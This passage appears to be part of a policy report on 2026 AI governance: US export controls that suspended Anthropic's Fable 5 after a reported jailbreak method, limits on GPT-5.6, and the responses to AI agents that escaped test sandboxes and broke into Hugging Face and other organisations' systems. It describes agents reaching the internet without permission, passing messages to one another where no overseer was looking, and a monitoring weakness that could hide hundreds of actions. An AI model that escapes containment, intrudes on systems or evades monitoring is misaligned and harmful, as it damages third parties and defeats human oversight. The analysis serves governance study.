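More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking for an end to the restrictions. The next day Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department, joined by National Cyber Director Cairncross. The two sides had been talking almost daily since the order.

On 26 June, Lutnick granted the first relief by exempting Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed off the market, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The more dangerous version came back first. This makes sense if the worry was who would use it, because officials could vet a short list of American organisations but not the general public.

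On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In return Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

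Anthropic published a longer list of commitments:

- Government testers get earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic tells officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and lets them test the fixes.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It helps the government and other developers agree on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

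It also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but interrupted more harmless coding work. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If Anthropic described their view fairly, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's testimony that the risk assessment came from CAISI. Both accounts could be true if CAISI judged the safeguards strong but its superiors still judged the remaining risk too high. CAISI could not clarify this publicly because the White House had told it to stop publishing assessments.

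### GPT-5.6 under a request

On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of partners first. Stan reported that the request came out of conversations with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The limited release began on 26 June with around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI called this "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and said it should not become the long-term default. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", as TechCentral reports.

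CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that the general release would follow on 9 July. A source told Mitchell that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right that the law required no permission, but OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse, given what had happened to Anthropic 12 days before Altman spoke to his staff.

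| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage when the government stepped in | On general sale for three days | Not yet released |
| Form of the intervention | Licence requirement with criminal and civil penalties | Request with no stated penalty |
| Who could use it meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 organisations |
| Time without general access | 19 days | 13 days from the limited release |
| What ended it | Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic made commitments | OpenAI announced a date after CAISI's tests and meetings with officials |

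The government may not have caused all of those 13 days. OpenAI also wrote that it was releasing the model in phases because tests could not capture every way of misusing it, so it might have started with a small group anyway, though it said a staggered rollout was not its preferred method. The choice of partners is easier to attribute to the government, because OpenAI normally picks its own.

### The law behind the letter

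In an "is informed" letter, Commerce privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for exports that the published rules would allow. Just Security notes that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to American makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment with customers in China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the departments of State, Defense and Energy. Lutnick could therefore act within a day.

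Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls, such as informing a company that it needs a licence, on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

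The main doubt is whether anything was exported. Anthropic ran the models on its own or its partners' servers. A customer in Toronto sent text to a model and got text back, but never received a copy of the model. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that BIS lacked it. That inference is sensible but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

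One of the government's two possible defenses of the order relies on the idea of a deemed export. The export rules treat a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as having exported it to that person's country. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that the order makes sense if access to a powerful model is like access to technical knowledge. He considers it unsettled whether existing law supports treating the two alike.

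The other defence is based on what the models write. The regulations define technology broadly enough that instructions for a cyberattack might count, as an article in Lawfare points out. But an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the letter controlled the models themselves and named no particular outputs. The letter also covered outputs that nobody had yet requested, but BIS has said that potential access alone is not a release.

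Even if access is an export, the order was very broad. Mayer Brown accepts that concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but says that requiring a licence for every foreign person in the world on that ground was unprecedented. An official might answer that a narrower ban would have been useless, since a user in Beijing can pretend to be in Toronto.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had consulted other departments and given public notice, as another part of section 4817 requires before Commerce controls an emerging technology. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters need no such consultation. His answer covers Commerce's usual practice under the regulations, but does not settle whether Commerce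 can also skip consultation under section 4817.

### Legion's lawsuit

The challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, which had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use it. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington to have the directive cancelled, arguing that the directive went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

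Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, which represented Legion. The court never ruled on whether remote access to a model is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again.

The controls lasted 18 days, which is very little time for a court to decide a new question of law. Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 on sale in the meantime only by disobeying the order, and wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison. A developer can budget for a fine under the EU's AI Act, but executives would have to serve a prison sentence themselves. This largely explains why a legally doubtful order worked at once.

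### Was it a legitimate emergency?

Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology. If officials thought that foreigners could get dangerous capabilities through a jailbreak, the cautious course was to stop access before arguing about the technical merits.

The dates fit this reading well. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday and the letter went out on Friday. Approved defenders regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and the public regained access to Fable 5 after Anthropic trained a classifier against the reported method. The request to OpenAI also suggests that officials were worried about hacking capabilities in general.

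The treatment of other models fits this explanation less well. According to Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities, and there is no public sign that Commerce restricted either model. If the government really had approved Fable 5 a few days earlier, its own testers had also missed the problem that led to the emergency.

On this reading, enforcement powers stopped the release, but prestige helped start the process. The government acted within a day of a warning from Amazon's chief executive. The 80 experts who thought the restrictions unwise were well respected in their field, yet the controls stayed in place for another 16 days. Officials may have believed Amazon partly because its warning seemed to go against its interest as an investor in Anthropic.

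### Was it retaliation?

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. The suspicion had some basis, since prominent officials had publicly attacked the company, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California later called the government's record supporting its February and March measures "slim". Anthropic had also just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, so a sudden shutdown could do it unusual harm.

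Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a weapon, since a government would eventually believe that description.

Several facts count against the idea that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. Retaliatory terms should have hurt or silenced the company, whereas the terms published on 30 June concern security and cooperation, and none requires Anthropic to drop its lawsuits or accept the Pentagon's conditions. The government had also been working with Anthropic for about ten weeks on the approach behind the June executive order. The trigger came from Amazon, which would lose money if Anthropic did badly. OpenAI then faced restrictions too,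 although it had no comparable feud with the administration.

Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received only a request. Fable 5 was already public, which could justify a stronger response, and Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request first. Hostility may still have made officials less patient with Anthropic's answer. Without a memo or testimony showing this, retaliation is a possible influence on the order's tone and speed but a poor explanation of its timing and terms.

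If retaliation did play a part, it was easier because the Commerce Secretary could send a private letter without another department's signature. Nobody outside his chain of command had to hear the evidence and agree. Because Anthropic depended on foreign customers and staff, a rule about foreigners then led to a worldwide shutdown.

### Was it a bargain?

Each side had something the other wanted. Officials wanted Mythos for cyber defence and a dependable early look at later models. Anthropic wanted Fable 5 back on sale before customers left and investors lost confidence. The commitments of 30 June gave both sides much of what they wanted. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That word suggests the settlement went beyond the repair of one classifier.

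Whether both sides gained from the deal depends on whether it is compared with longer controls or with no controls at all. Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic $10 million a day in sales and the commitments cost $60 million in total. If the controls would otherwise have lasted another 40 days, signing saved the company $340 million. But if Lutnick had never sent the letter, Anthropic would have been $240 million better off, because it would have avoided both the $180 million in sales lost over the 18 days of controls and the $60 million for the commitments.

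How much the government obtained from Anthropic is also uncertain. Anthropic had shared models with official testers for nearly two years, and it described its commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. By Dahl's test, only the new commitments count as evidence of the government's power, and outsiders cannot tell which ones were new. The episode also hurt the government abroad, where some European lawmakers called it proof of an American "kill switch" and a reason to build their own AI.

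OpenAI's conduct supports the bargaining interpretation more clearly, because the company said it was accepting a short restriction to reach general release sooner. According to S&P Global, Kessler later told the House committee that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" for restricting models whose developers ignored the voluntary framework, and that companies had now learned this. The order against one company had made requests to the others more persuasive.

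In such a bargain, each side's power came mostly from the other's dependence on it, and enforcement powers determined which side was under time pressure. Money mattered less than one might expect. A recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, but this did not delay the withdrawal of Fable 5. The funding did help pay for engineers who could build a new classifier in two weeks.

The order was probably best explained as an emergency action, and its end as the result of bargaining. Officials had a real reason to act quickly on 12 June, but by the end of the month they were obtaining promises about models that did not yet exist, which repairing Fable 5 did not require.

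### The proposal that was ready

The shutdown fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than Amazon's discovery does. Officials knew about the discovery before the public did, and nobody reported an attack that used it. The shutdown affected customers around the world on a Friday evening without warning. This may be why the experts' letter, the questions from Congress and Legion's lawsuit were mostly about the government's conduct and less about the model's danger.

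Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it.

Such a scale would help a company decide which report to deal with first and give officials a stated threshold for intervening. But the scores would depend on who assigned them. Anthropic would have scored Amazon's method very low on the first question because weaker models could do the same things, while an official worried about what else the method might unlock would have scored it higher. The companies were writing the first draft, which again gave them the proposer's advantage. Because the White House's testing framework is still secret, outsiders cannot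 tell whether it includes any of the four questions.

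## The agent break-ins and the responses to them, July to December 2026

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved organisations. The same day, agents that OpenAI was testing took control of a service inside the company's research network. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Officials were helping to decide who could use the finished product, but nothing public suggests that they knew about the test.

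OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them without the safeguards that customers' versions have, in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while searching for material to help them complete the test.

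Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Some came from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July with its safeguards on. A government that reviewed every public launch that summer would have had no reason to examine the research model.

Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that a configuration mistake at Irregular, a company that runs tests for Anthropic, caused the incidents by giving Claude real internet access in what should have been a simulation. At the end of September, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counted four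 cases at Anthropic and also mentioned Meta.

OpenAI had another escape in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. By 23 October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Who knew, and when

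| Incident | When the developer knew | When the affected party knew | When a public authority knew | Who decided what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents misuse OpenAI's research network, May to early July | A team saw signs around 26 May; alerts followed on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI was the affected party; it told the maker of the software on 6 July | No known notice | OpenAI, which let the test continue in June and resumed testing on 7 July after repairs |
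| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July; OpenAI told it the likely source on 20 July | Law enforcement, from Hugging Face, by 16 July; the European Commission, from OpenAI, before 21 July | OpenAI, which stopped the tests on 20 July and all use of the research model by 25 July |
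| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | During the review that followed the Hugging Face break-in | Unclear | The European Commission, before Anthropic went public at the end of July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI research model reaches the internet, September | About 20 September | Unclear whether anyone outside was affected | Unclear | OpenAI, which paused training for 11 days |

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier. Agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time. When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that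 some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

The state reporting laws might not have helped much. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal service. If it had treated this as a reportable incident, California's normal 15-day limit would have given it until 20 July to report, a week after the agents' attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour limit was not in force, but it would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, an intrusion confined to a developer's own servers may not meet either law's definition of an incident, and neither state's office could have ordered OpenAI to stop testing.

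The authorities that did learn of the break-in relied on companies to tell them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company reported the attack to law enforcement, though it did not yet know who was responsible. Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them voluntarily before going public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and published it on 21 July, so it could have given the Commission about a day's notice at most.

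In describing its initial response, OpenAI named lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, and the affected companies, but no public authority. OpenAI (2026) also said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. In 2025, the attorneys general had secured the committee's power to halt a release. There is no sign that the committee used that power here, and the research model was not due for release anyway.

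### The pauses and the two Astra decisions

In the following months OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several pieces of work. The question for each is whether an authority had asked.

| Decision | Reason the company gave | Known part of an authority | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced 18 August) | To strengthen isolation and monitoring | None | Over; the largest training run restarted on 28 August |
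| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, then limits access to its hacking abilities (August and September) | Its own rules for models at the "Critical" cyber level | The White House was informed; British and American testers saw the model before release | Released |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training (August) | To improve security and alignment | None | Unclear; the training pause was to last several weeks |
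| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (20 September) | A model had reached the internet | None | Over since 1 October |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Concerns raised by its own researchers | None | No new date seems to have followed |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models (November) | Its misuse filters needed work | None, by Amodei's account | Still in force |

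OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the August pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it tested smaller ones. Many other jobs stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

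GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber danger in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Broadly, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The rules required stronger safeguards before OpenAI could proceed. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

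By 1 September OpenAI was confident that Astra was Critical. OpenAI decided, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), that the safeguards were good enough for a release, but at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Members of its Daybreak programme for defenders would get access later.

The official's word "voluntarily" is not conclusive on its own, because the White House generally says that it does not approve releases. OpenAI's conduct gives the official's account some support. In June the company publicly described the limited release of GPT-5.6 and complained about it, so it had no obvious reason to hide a similar request in August. Officials could still have influenced who tested Astra's hacking abilities, because the new testing framework, whose text remains secret, may give them a say over early users.

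There is even less evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped the rollout the day before its chief executive signed an AI safety accord at the White House, and a launch that went wrong that week would have embarrassed both the company and the White House. But the timing could easily be a coincidence, since OpenAI reportedly stopped the rollout because its researchers objected.

### Reasons other than the safety policy

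Even if nobody asked OpenAI to pause, its own rules may not fully explain why it did. The company had at least three other concerns.

One pressure on OpenAI was new regulation. The office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, published coverage that described both OpenAI's August announcement and a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. The EU's enforcement powers had taken effect five days before the announcement. OpenAI had also just seen the government take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market within a day of a warning about a much smaller problem.

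Another was liability. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the break-in would raise questions about who pays for such damage, and that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, which made a bitter lawsuit less likely. A second break-in would have been harder to excuse, because OpenAI could no longer say it had not foreseen one.

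Customers' concerns are a weaker explanation for the training pauses, which customers could not see. They might explain some of the care over Astra, since a business will hesitate to give an agent its passwords if similar agents have just attacked another company. But Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

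A company can act on all of these at once, and a government might influence its decision to pause without requesting a pause. Suppose a 14-day pause costs the company $140 million in delayed sales, at $10 million a day, and cuts the chance of another serious break-in from 10% to 4%. If such a break-in would cost the company $1 billion in legal claims and lost customers, the pause saves an expected $60 million, which is less than it costs. If the company also expects the government to respond to a break-in by taking its models off the market, at a further cost of $2 billion, the expected saving rises to $180 million and exceeds the cost of the pause.

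The figures are invented, but the mechanism is Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and it leaves very little evidence. OpenAI's actions suggest that its engineers and managers really were worried about the next escape. The company announced its two-week pause only after it had ended, which would be an odd choice if the aim was to impress legislators. It also put money into changes that outsiders could hardly see, including new monitoring that it estimated added about 20% to the computing costs of the work it monitored. These actions do not show what staff feared most about another escape, and the company's documents are unlikely to mention a fear of regulators even if it was decisive.

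OpenAI also resumed training quickly, ending its September pause after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. The company itself decided what had to be fixed and when the repairs were good enough.

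### The EU sends its first requests

The European Commission was the first authority to respond to the break-ins with a power made for frontier models, although its first requests also covered other matters. In late August, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect, its AI Office sent two sets of requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

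The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said on 9 October that they were developers of the most advanced models around the world. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, outside evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models.

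On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin relays that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

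It is not entirely clear how many rounds of requests the Commission sent. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company, with replies received on 24 November, and Bloomberg dates the Commission's contact about the break-ins to October. The Commission most likely sent a general request in August and a more specific one in October, but neither outlet says so. The legal form of the requests is also uncertain. Mondaq describes such requests as binding, while Hardwareluxx points out that the Commission distinguishes simple requests from those made by formal decision, and has not said which it used.

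Either way, the Commission got more from the requests than it had from voluntary cooperation, but the replies did not arrive until 126 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. By then OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, shelved its successor, and stopped and restarted training twice.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, and a fine would take longer. Bloomberg also noted that opening proceedings could worsen relations with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

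### Does the law reach a model that is still in testing?

The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market, and experts cited by Hardwareluxx think the Act does not apply to the incidents.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. This exception seems a poor fit, even though the attack hit a real company's servers, because OpenAI meant to run the test in a sandbox and failed to keep it there.

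A Commission official gave Euronews another argument, that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of testing and the consequences affect the EU market. This makes practical sense, because a victim in Paris suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But it is weaker as a reading of the text, which exempts an activity without mentioning its consequences. The facts may not support the argument either, because Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or datasets, according to Hardwareluxx. The Commission would therefore have to identify which part of the EU market the attack affected.

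Bloomberg's sources described a third route, in which the breach could be a failure of risk assessment during internal research rather than the escape itself. Article 55's duty to reduce systemic risks covers risks that come from a model's development, and that coverage would mean little if everything before the launch were exempt.

This argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 than for the research model. GPT-5.6 had been on general sale for two days when the break-in at Hugging Face began, so OpenAI already owed the Article 55 duties for it if it was available in the EU. Testing a model already on sale is not obviously testing "prior to" its release. OpenAI could answer that the agents ran with reduced safeguards and that no customer had that version. It would be much harder for the Commission to argue that the duty covers the research model, which nobody planned to sell.

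If the Commission's view prevails, it will have a legal basis for overseeing internal deployment. If the companies win, the EU will still be able to question them about released models, but the Act might not cover the next escape by a research model. The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide, which usually takes years.

### The White House accord

The American response relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. It has no legal force. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

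- Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

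The accord's language about hacking shows that the break-ins influenced the text. The accord also covers training, which a rule about public launches would miss. But it creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In the passages quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditors report to the company's board, and no official has a right to see their findings. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

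On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate federal policy. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

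The FTC enforces consumer-protection and competition law. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, though the break-in may have given investigators more to ask about. The FTC can demand documents and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, but it has no power to approve models.

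Clayton's force can therefore influence developers without threatening them. A company that ignored the accord would have to explain itself to a group that includes the head of an agency investigating it and a senior official at the Pentagon, which can refuse it contracts. But dropping an investigation in exchange for compliance with an unrelated promise would be improper, and there is no evidence that anyone has suggested it.

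The force met the companies on 3 December and set deadlines, which Reuters lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

Somewhat oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards those auditors will check are due. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be judging its own advice. The board committees may also meet on or before the day the standards are due, when there will be little compliance to review.

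### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had proposed a more demanding measure, embedded evaluators, in the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with much the same access as its staff. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since given METR and two other private evaluators this kind of access.

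The accord's auditors check whether a company's controls operate as intended. This helps when a company neglects well-designed controls, but may help less when the design is wrong. In June, OpenAI's rules did not require monitoring of every training and testing run in which a model used tools, so an auditor could have found the company following its rules while agents left messages for one another where nobody in charge was looking. An embedded evaluator with access to the agents' records might have found the messages and asked about their purpose.

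That advantage depends on what happens after the evaluator asks. OpenAI's own employees saw some of the activity in May and June, but the test continued. If an outsider had the same access but no right to go to the board or the public, the staff on call might still have let the test continue.

METR and Redwood Research have shown that outside reviewers can inform the public about a developer's systems when they are able to publish. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. They said publicly that they had not verified the repairs, as The Straits Times reports.

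METR could presumably serve in both roles, because the accord allows "an independent external auditor or evaluator". In either role, the company would choose its evaluator and could replace it, which would give the company some of the power that Boeing had over its inspectors. An evaluator that wanted another contract would have a reason to be lenient. METR may worry less about losing a contract than an accounting firm would, because its influence comes largely from its reputation for independence.

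Auditors and embedded evaluators can stop a launch only if the company gives them that right, and they are not public authorities. Officials who want the findings have to ask the company, read what the evaluators publish, or pass a law.

### What the authorities gained

No authority is known to have delayed, restricted or stopped a release in this period because of the break-ins. The Commission obtained documents and may soon have a formal case, while the White House obtained promises and dates. OpenAI and Anthropic decided what to pause, for how long, and what had to change before they resumed.

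The public record is a better guide to Brussels than to Washington, though. The Commission must take formal steps to impose a fine, and these eventually become known. American officials had just shown with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that they could change a release with a private letter or a conversation. If someone at the White House had told OpenAI in September that launching GPT-6.1 Astra would be unwise, the public record might look the same as it does now. There is no evidence of such a conversation, but this is weaker proof that none took place, because the American government keeps its testing framework secret.

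Regulators can also use the information and promises they get from companies to control them later. In the EU, the Commission could use the companies' replies to show a breach, and could make binding any commitments they offer on containing models during testing. In the United States, if a company publicly promised to keep its models from hacking and then did not install the controls, the FTC might claim that it had deceived its customers. The FTC would have to show that customers relied on the promise or were likely to, and the company would have many grounds to dispute the claim if the promise was a voluntary accord in general terms.

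The 31 December deadline will allow a simple version of Dahl's test. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with outside evaluators before the accord, so if they announce an auditor by then, they may only be renaming an existing arrangement. If a signatory that had let no outsider check its controls before September appoints an auditor, that would be better evidence that the White House had changed a developer's behaviour.

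## The argument for a legal power to block releases

Several proposals in Congress would let a public authority make some of the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made for themselves after the agent break-ins. Some members of both parties want binding rules for frontier developers. But from January a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president, and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in its overview *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

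The strongest power on offer is gatekeeping power. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for applying it to AI, calls this approval regulation. Companies have to show by experiment that their products are safe, and may need approval even to develop them. The argument for such a power over frontier models has four premises:

1. Developers do not bear all the harm that a release may cause.
2. A regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones well enough.
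3. Preventing the harm is worth the delay.
4. Lawmakers can keep the power from capture and political abuse.

The argument needs all four premises. For example, if developers release some models too early but regulators cannot tell which ones, they would block releases more or less at random.

### Who pays for the harm?

A developer collects the revenue from releasing a model, but a cyberattack or engineered disease that the model enabled would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. *Certified Safe* calls this a market failure and argues that competition makes it worse. It cites a report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to speed up testing to meet a launch date. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the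 past two years. Developers sometimes delay a release at their own expense, as OpenAI did in 2026, so the argument assumes only that they will do so too rarely.

Liability might correct this without giving officials a veto. The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should make developers pay for the harm their models do even if they were not careless. He also proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A developer that expected to pay for its risks would have a reason to delay a release when delay was worthwhile, and it knows its own model better than any official does. Castro (2026) makes a similar point about speech in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, noting that American law generally punishes harmful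 speech after publication instead of requiring permission first.

The standard reply, which the economist Steven Shavell gave in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), is that liability works badly when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims might never sue it. Both problems seem likely with frontier models. A hospital may never learn which model helped its attacker. The largest developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but much of that value is expected future profit, which a catastrophe could wipe out before any court awarded damages.

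Shavell also thought that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand a risk better than regulators do, and he favoured using both. Most current proposals do so. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) says that obeying a federal safety law should not protect a company from being sued, and ARI says the same.

### Telling dangerous models from safe ones

*Certified Safe* bases its process on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. The developer of a very large model would first need permission to train it, and would have to describe the model, its expected abilities and the security around it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for a legal release and the developer would plan experiments to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. If the model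 met every requirement, the regulator would set the conditions for deploying and monitoring it.

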